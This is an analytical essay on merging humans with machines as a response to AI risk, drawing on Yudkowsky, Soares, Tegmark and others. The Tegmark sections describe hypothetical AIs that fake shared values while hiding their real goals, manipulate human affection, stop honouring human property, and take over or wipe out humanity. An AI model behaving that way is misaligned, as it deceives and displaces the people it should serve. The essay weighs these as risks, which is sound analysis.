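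Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is solvable in principle, but that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that merely sounds right. They compare these researchers to the alchemists, who were sure they were learning to turn lead into gold. In most of science, people survive this kind of mistake and experiments eventually correct it, but the first serious mistake with superintelligence could leave no one alive to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced researchers could more reliably reach correct theories from slight evidence, as Einstein did with general relativity long before satellite clocks confirmed it.

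Many AI researchers would rather have AI solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to do this would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that people could not check its proposals. They call humans "pre-aligned" because the smartest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else.

This plan would enhance human researchers without joining them to an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares need them only to finish a research problem before superintelligence exists, whereas merged humans would have to match it afterward. Enhanced researchers have no AI half whose goals could differ from their own, and the reason to trust them is that they still have human brains. A halt would also remove the deadline that merging has to meet. Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that enhancement by itself is "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032".

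*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a web page for possible collaborators, recommends reading on how enhancement might work. Most of it is about genetics, including embryo selection and an argument that adults might be able to edit genes in their own brains. Brain-computer interfaces come last, labelled "speculations". In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky included scanning brains and upgrading the uploads in a list of "Hail Mary passes", or desperate long shots. He called this quite dangerous, but without "the utter lethality" of AI. So he does not seem to object in principle to human minds becoming non-biological.

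A halt to AI development long enough for genetic enhancement would also allow time for much better implants, so it would weaken the objection that merging cannot be ready in time. But the machine half of a merged system could still outgrow the human half, and the machine's goals would still need to be right.

The halt is also the least certain part of the plan. Yudkowsky told Horgan in 2016 that he could not see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long. By 2023 he was publicly calling for a halt, though he said he did not expect the world to do it. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) describes enhancement as Yudkowsky's main way out, or at least one of them, once people have managed some unstable delay. Yudkowsky and Soares are more guarded, calling enhancement the most promising of many options but saying it is very uncertain whether it would work.

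### Whether smarter people could be trusted

If a machine much smarter than everyone is frightening, a person that smart might be too. Some of Yudkowsky's readers go further and say that leaving alignment to future enhanced humans is the same as the AI companies' plan to leave it to future AIs, with people in place of the machines. Relying on enhanced humans might even be worse, since society lets developers control software in ways it would not let anyone control a person.

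Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an enhanced person would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as other people, while even an AI trained to sound human has very different motives underneath. They add that the enhanced researchers need to be only smart enough to solve the alignment problem, so they would not have to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger. They concede that any group that builds a superintelligence might cheat or seize power, and they call this worry entirely reasonable. But they think the risk is tractable if the researchers are visibly altruistic to begin with, are enhanced slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with good incentives.

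This reply depends mostly on the steps being small, which is consistent with "Growing Up is Hard". People a little smarter than von Neumann would still be close to the range in which human brains are known to work. Yudkowsky applies the same caution to character. In the 2023 interview he said that breeding people to be nicer than anyone has ever been would take them outside what human psychology has adapted to, and that strange things would happen to them.

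Choosing altruistic people may be hard. *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes that everyone would have access to enhancement, because restricting it to the morally good seems largely infeasible and ethically fraught. If so, some enhanced people would go into AI research, drawn by the money and by problems that appeal to clever people. They might speed it up more than they sped up alignment or regulation, so a halt would have to stop them too.

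### What would be lost

*Value is Fragile*, another essay from January 2009, explains what Yudkowsky thinks is at stake. He claims that the future will be nearly worthless unless the goals that shape it carry over human morals, and what he calls metamorals, reliably and in detail. (Metamorals are roughly the standards by which people judge and revise their morals.)

Yudkowsky says he would be happy with a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like humans and whose lives he could never understand, and he thinks the future will look like that if things go well. If our descendants do not inherit human values, he expects a dull future instead.

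His best-known example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values except the wish to avoid repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of having helped a friend but not care whether the friend existed. A third might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, much like Bostrom's Disneyland without children, though Yudkowsky was not sure such a mind was possible. In each case most of human value remains, but losing one part ruins the rest.

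He also argues that a mind with the wrong values would not correct itself. A mind without boredom, for example, would lack the value it needed to see endless repetition as a mistake. He says human boredom came from our particular evolution, and that most possible minds would explore only until they had found the best option and then stick to it.

Yudkowsky does not apply the essay to brain implants, so applying it to merging is again an inference. He says that the standard for improving on human morals is physically present in our brains and nowhere else, which seems to favour merging, because a merged system contains a human brain. But a half-human mind could have many human values and still lack one that mattered. The brain in it would also be undergoing the sort of modification that "Growing Up is Hard" warns about, and the person might not notice what had been lost.

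It wouldn't help much either if the AI felt like part of the person. niplav quotes the writer Tim Urban's realisation about Musk's idea: "The AI would be me. Fully." Someone could feel this way about a planner whose goals differed from their own.

*On the fragility of values*, a reply to this line of thought, offers the most hopeful reading for a merger. It argues that values are fragile while people are trying to define them but fairly robust once fully specified. An AI that maximised the sum of complete human values and some other goal could still produce a good world, provided the two were suitably scaled. A living person already has the complete set, so nobody would have to write it down. But the person's values would still have to count in the sum. If Shulman is right and the machine half ends up doing almost all the thinking, they would count only as much as the machine's goals allowed,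 and someone would have to get those goals right beforehand.

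## Tegmark: cyborgs, uploads and descendants as possible futures

Bostrom and Yudkowsky mostly ask whether people could merge with machines in time. Max Tegmark also asks what the world would be like afterwards and who would run it. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes twelve futures that might follow the race to build human-level AI. Some include cyborgs and uploads, and in others machines replace people.

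The title refers to three stages of life. Bacteria are Life 1.0 because evolution shapes both their bodies and their behaviour. Humans are Life 2.0 because they can learn, which Tegmark compares to installing new software. Life 3.0 would also design its own hardware. In *The Third Stage Of Life?*, an extract from the book, he suggests that people with pacemakers and artificial knees might already count as Life 2.1. Like Musk, he sees merging as continuing something people already do.

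### Mechanical birds

Tegmark sees an upload as the extreme case of a cyborg, where software is the only human part left. He expects people to find both very tempting if superintelligence arrives. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it staring at ultra-intelligent machines that had to explain their discoveries in baby talk. Moravec also dismissed the genetic route that Yudkowsky prefers, calling a genetically engineered superhuman "just a second-rate kind of robot" because its designers could work only with what DNA can build.

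Tegmark says that no known law of physics rules out cyborgs or uploads, but he doubts that they will come first. He draws an analogy with flight, which he credits to his wife, Meia. Engineers worked out how to build mechanical birds only in 2011, more than a century after the Wright brothers flew. Airlines showed no interest, even though flapping wings use less energy, because aeroplanes already suited their needs. Tegmark suspects that a human-level thinking machine can likewise have a simpler design than the brain, and that people will find such a design before they manage to copy or upload a brain. Evolution was limited to brains that could assemble, repair and reproduce themselves and run on about twelve watts, but engineers can ignore those requirements at first.

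This argument is stronger against uploads than against implants, because an implant does not have to reproduce a brain. Tegmark still extends it to "enhanced or digital brains", and reports that most AI researchers expected those to be harder to build than an AI designed from scratch. But Bostrom's chapter is more useful on why implants in particular are hard.

The story of the mechanical bird also suggests that merging might never happen. Airlines still had no use for the bird once it worked, and Tegmark thinks it is not obvious that anyone would make cyborgs or uploads after building a superintelligent machine. He writes that the Neanderthals might have done very well with another 100,000 years to get smarter, but *Homo sapiens* never gave them that long.

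If people do not invent the technology for merging themselves, Tegmark sees only one other way to get it, which is for superintelligent machines to invent it for them. The machines would need goals that led them to do this. On that path, someone has to solve alignment before anybody can merge, so merging cannot be the solution.

### Cyborgs who live by property rights

Tegmark's most detailed picture of a merged world is his "libertarian utopia", in which humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences share the Earth, which they have divided into zones. The human-only zones ban enhanced people and clever machines, and life there is much like today's, with less poverty and disease. Cyborgs, uploads, robots and ordinary people mingle in the mixed zones. Uploads can copy themselves and trade memories, so they feel less like separate individuals. The superintelligent AIs live in the machine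 zones, among factories and computers.

The only rule that applies everywhere is the protection of private property. The AIs are far richer than anyone else, and land is the only thing they want to buy from humans. Most landowners in the mixed zones therefore sell them a little land for a permanent income.

The AIs in this world own most of the machine zones, where nearly all the computing happens, and "no other entities can challenge their power". Cyborgs depend on the AIs' respect for property just as unmodified humans do. Musk and Buterin wanted merging to leave no superior intelligence separate from people, and this world falls well short of that.

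Tegmark doubts that the respect would last. The AIs would need nothing from humans and could do all human work better and more cheaply, so he asks why they should keep honouring human property, or keep humans at all. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, another advocate of merging, thinks AIs will respect humans for having created them. Tegmark answers that gratitude is a human emotion and that nobody should assume AIs will have it. He adds that gratitude to the DNA that created them does not stop humans from using birth control.

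A better reason might be that AIs need property rights to deal with one another, and would worry about the precedent if one of them robbed the humans. But Tegmark's account of stable power, from an earlier chapter, makes this less reassuring. He describes it as a Nash equilibrium, in which any party that changed its strategy would be worse off. A government has to offer its citizens some benefit, for example, because otherwise they may overthrow it. Humans with nothing to sell and no means of revolt could not punish AIs for breaking the rules. They would have to rely on other AIs to do so, and the AIs could agree that the rules covered only AIs.

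Humans might also lose everything without any theft. Tegmark suggests that AIs could persuade people to sell them the land, for example by offering to save a seller's sick child. Birth rates might also keep falling among busy, well-entertained people, which could end humanity in a few thousand years.

Even the people who merged might not do well. Tegmark expects many of the very wealthiest to use the technology, and wonders who else would get it. Far more intelligent minds might find an uploaded human about as interesting as a simulated snail. Someone could also legally take a copy of an enemy's upload and torture it for longer than any biological body could survive, because the law would protect only property.

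### Implants for everyone

The egalitarian utopia avoids two of these problems because it has no property and no superintelligence. Tegmark takes it from *Manna*, a 2003 novel by Marshall Brain. Robots use free designs to build whatever people ask for, and everyone receives enough income to meet any reasonable need. Humans, cyborgs and uploads live together peacefully.

In this world, most people who want a brain implant have one, or at least could. The system, called Vertebrane, lets people access the world's information by thought and can replace their sensory input with a virtual experience. It can exercise someone's body while they read a book, without their feeling the exertion. It can also monitor what people see and hear, and temporarily take away control of their muscles if they seem about to commit a crime. Policing in this world therefore routinely uses the write access to the brain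 that niplav warns about.

The robots do nearly all the work and seem rather intelligent, and Tegmark objects that people treat them as slaves and take for granted that they feel nothing. He also doubts that the arrangement would last, because the novel never explains why superintelligence does not exist yet, and Vertebrane keeps improving and might become superintelligent itself.

Some of the system's users might also set off an intelligence explosion. In the novel, a large group called Vites live almost entirely in virtual reality while the system feeds and washes their bodies. They seem uninterested in having children. A new technology promises to let them live longer as brains without bodies, and Tegmark thinks uploading would be a natural next step. An uploaded Vite would no longer be bound by the limits of the brain, and he sees no clear obstacle to enlarging its mind until it can improve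 itself.

In that case, merging would have produced the superintelligence it was supposed to protect people from. An advocate could reply that the superintelligence would at least have started out as a person. But only one person, or a few, would have become superintelligent, and Buterin wanted to merge to avoid that kind of concentration of power.

Tegmark considers a remedy he calls the gatekeeper, a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent anyone from building another, with as little interference as possible. Cyborgs could live under it indefinitely. But its builders would still have to solve the alignment problem, because they would have to give it that goal and make sure it kept the goal while it rewrote itself.

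### Heirs and conquerors

Some people would accept a future without humans if the right kind of machine inherited it. In Tegmark's descendants scenario, AIs replace humanity gently. Anyone who wants one can raise a charming robot child that learns its parents' values and returns their affection. A worldwide one-child policy gradually phases humans out, although Tegmark thinks falling birth rates might be enough without one. The AIs treat the last humans so well that these people feel like the luckiest generation ever.

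Tegmark acknowledges the appeal of AI descendants. Everyone already expects to die and leave the world to others. Parents are usually happy to have a child who is smarter than they are and achieves what they only dreamed of, even if they won't live to see it all. The heirs in this scenario would just be a different kind of being, and perhaps a nobler one. Mr Porter, a menswear retailer that covered the book in its journal, listed the scenario first among three reasons to be cheerful about AI.

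Tegmark mainly doubts whether the heirs would keep human values once there were no humans to please. The robotic children might only pretend to share those values and put off their real plans, such as turning everything into paper clips, until the last people had died happy. Human affection is easy to manipulate, so an AI with almost any goals could make people love it and believe it shared their values. People could try to bind their heirs with something like a will, but no humans would be left to enforce it.

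In the conquerors scenario, AIs kill everyone because they see humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. People feel very differently about this scenario and the descendants scenario, but Tegmark points out that the two are remarkably similar over the billions of years that follow. They differ only in how the AIs treat the last humans and in what those humans believe will happen after they are gone.

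He adapts a story of Moravec's to show how wrong such beliefs could be. Humanity receives a computer program by radio from another civilisation and runs it. The program is an AI that improves itself, takes over, and rebuilds the solar system to power enormous antennas. The last humans die thinking that it must at least be doing something magnificent, but the antennas only rebroadcast the original message, which is a kind of computer virus that someone made as a joke billions of years ago.

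A merged system would begin as a person with human values, which gives it an initial advantage over a robotic child as a safe heir. But if the machine half ends up doing nearly all the thinking, as Shulman expects, later versions would have little that was human beyond their ancestry. People would have the same trouble checking what values those versions really had.

### A universe with nobody to experience it

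Tegmark also expects some critics to say that AIs cannot be humanity's heirs because they are not conscious. He defines consciousness as subjective experience, so a system is conscious if it feels like something to be that system. He thinks nobody should dismiss the possibility that a superintelligence would have no subjective experience.

If an unconscious AI eliminated humanity and spread through space, Tegmark thinks everything of value would be gone. He says consciousness is "how our Universe gets meaning", since galaxies are beautiful only because someone sees and experiences them. Without it, the result would be "a huge and meaningless waste of space", however elaborate the AI's buildings. Tegmark calls this arguably the worst scenario imaginable. Bostrom's economy of outsourced mental functions could have much the same result.

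The worry applies to individuals too. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Life's third act*, Tegmark asks what the point would be of uploading yourself into a robot that talks and acts like you but feels nothing. He suggests that this would be suicide from your own point of view, even if your friends never noticed. He is writing about uploads, but someone who replaced their brain with implants piece by piece could run the same risk, and their behaviour might not reveal it.

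Alignment in the usual sense does not settle this. Tegmark says that consciousness is irrelevant to how dangerous an AI is, because a driverless car that hits you does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. He also considers building unconscious AIs on purpose, so that they could work for people without suffering. He calls this a risky gamble, because such an AI would be the worst possible heir if it escaped.

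Consciousness may not be enough either. Yudkowsky argues in "Value is Fragile" that losing a single human value could ruin the future, and a conscious mind could still lack one. Tegmark leaves the question open, asking readers whether they would be happy with future beings who seem content but whose goals look pointlessly banal.

### Whether it is a bias to prefer humans

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Émile Torres (2026) quotes a definition of AI successionists from the news site Vox. AI successionists are people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and possibly its moral superior, so they object to holding AI back or even to aligning it with human values. They accept that humans may go extinct. To them, wanting biological humans to continue can look like mere prejudice in favour of one's own species.

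Tegmark has some sympathy with the complaint. In an interview for Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*, he said he hated "carbon chauvinism", the attitude that nothing can be smart unless it is made of carbon atoms or cells. But he can reply without appealing to biology. If experience is what gives the universe value, humans matter because they have experiences, and nobody yet knows whether the machines would. Replacing beings who are certainly conscious with beings who may not be would be reckless, especially as nobody could undo the mistake.

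This is a good reply for now, but it would fail if people learned how to test for consciousness and the machines passed. Tegmark could then say that the machines' consciousness justifies sharing the world with them, but not the disappearance of humans. He also denies that a civilisation is morally better just because it is more powerful. His attachment to humanity seems to go further than these arguments. He told Ask A Biologist that trying to make ourselves obsolete as fast as possible was "embarrassingly unambitious and lame".

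Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to take over from our species, provided they themselves become the posthumans. They hope an aligned superintelligence will let them merge with machines and upload their minds. So even a merger that worked perfectly could end biological humanity. By Tegmark's standard this would be a disaster only if the transformed people were no longer conscious, but many people would surely object anyway.

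### From a survey to a prohibition

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark asks readers which futures they want rather than choosing one himself. He reports that his friends and colleagues reached no consensus, and that people who liked a scenario usually disliked something about it too. The book therefore lists problems that merger would leave unsolved more than it rejects merger.

He has since taken a firmer position in public. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. A headline listed in AI Fans' *Max Tegmark* describes the statement's backers as prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists.

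This is quite a change from 2017, when Tegmark wrote that the only viable way to give up technology broadly was a global totalitarian state, because any country that kept a powerful technology would gradually overtake those that gave it up. The 2025 statement is narrower, since it covers only superintelligence, but the incentive to cheat is still a problem. Perhaps the best answer is that a country gains nothing by secretly building a machine that it cannot control either.

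In an interview with the science communicator Brian Keating, which InternetUA reported in October 2026, Tegmark said people should think of superintelligence as a new species, not just a tool. He argued that a species is something that can maintain its complexity and copy itself, and that AI can obviously copy itself. Robots smarter and stronger than humans could also clear land, build factories and make more robots. He asked whether humans would still be in charge of the Earth after that and, if not, why they should ever agree to it.

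He compared humans in such a world to horses and ants. People keep horses because they find them useful or like them, but destroy ants that get in the way. If robots wanted to cover California with data centres and the residents resisted, the robots might treat them as an obstacle and call what followed self-defence. Incompatible goals would be enough to cause this conflict, even if the robots did not hate humans.

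Altman starts from a similar picture of rival species in "The Merge", but he concludes that humans should join the other species, while Tegmark concludes that they should not create it. TheBlaze's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity* mentions the essay and describes Tegmark as disturbed by Altman's ambitions, but it does not quote him saying so.

The prohibition his institute wants would not affect Neuralink's patients or anyone else who uses an implant to type. Like Yudkowsky's halt, it would give people more time to develop better implants. But a human-machine system that could keep pace with a superintelligence would itself be a superintelligence, so the prohibition would presumably also apply to the merger Buterin has in mind.
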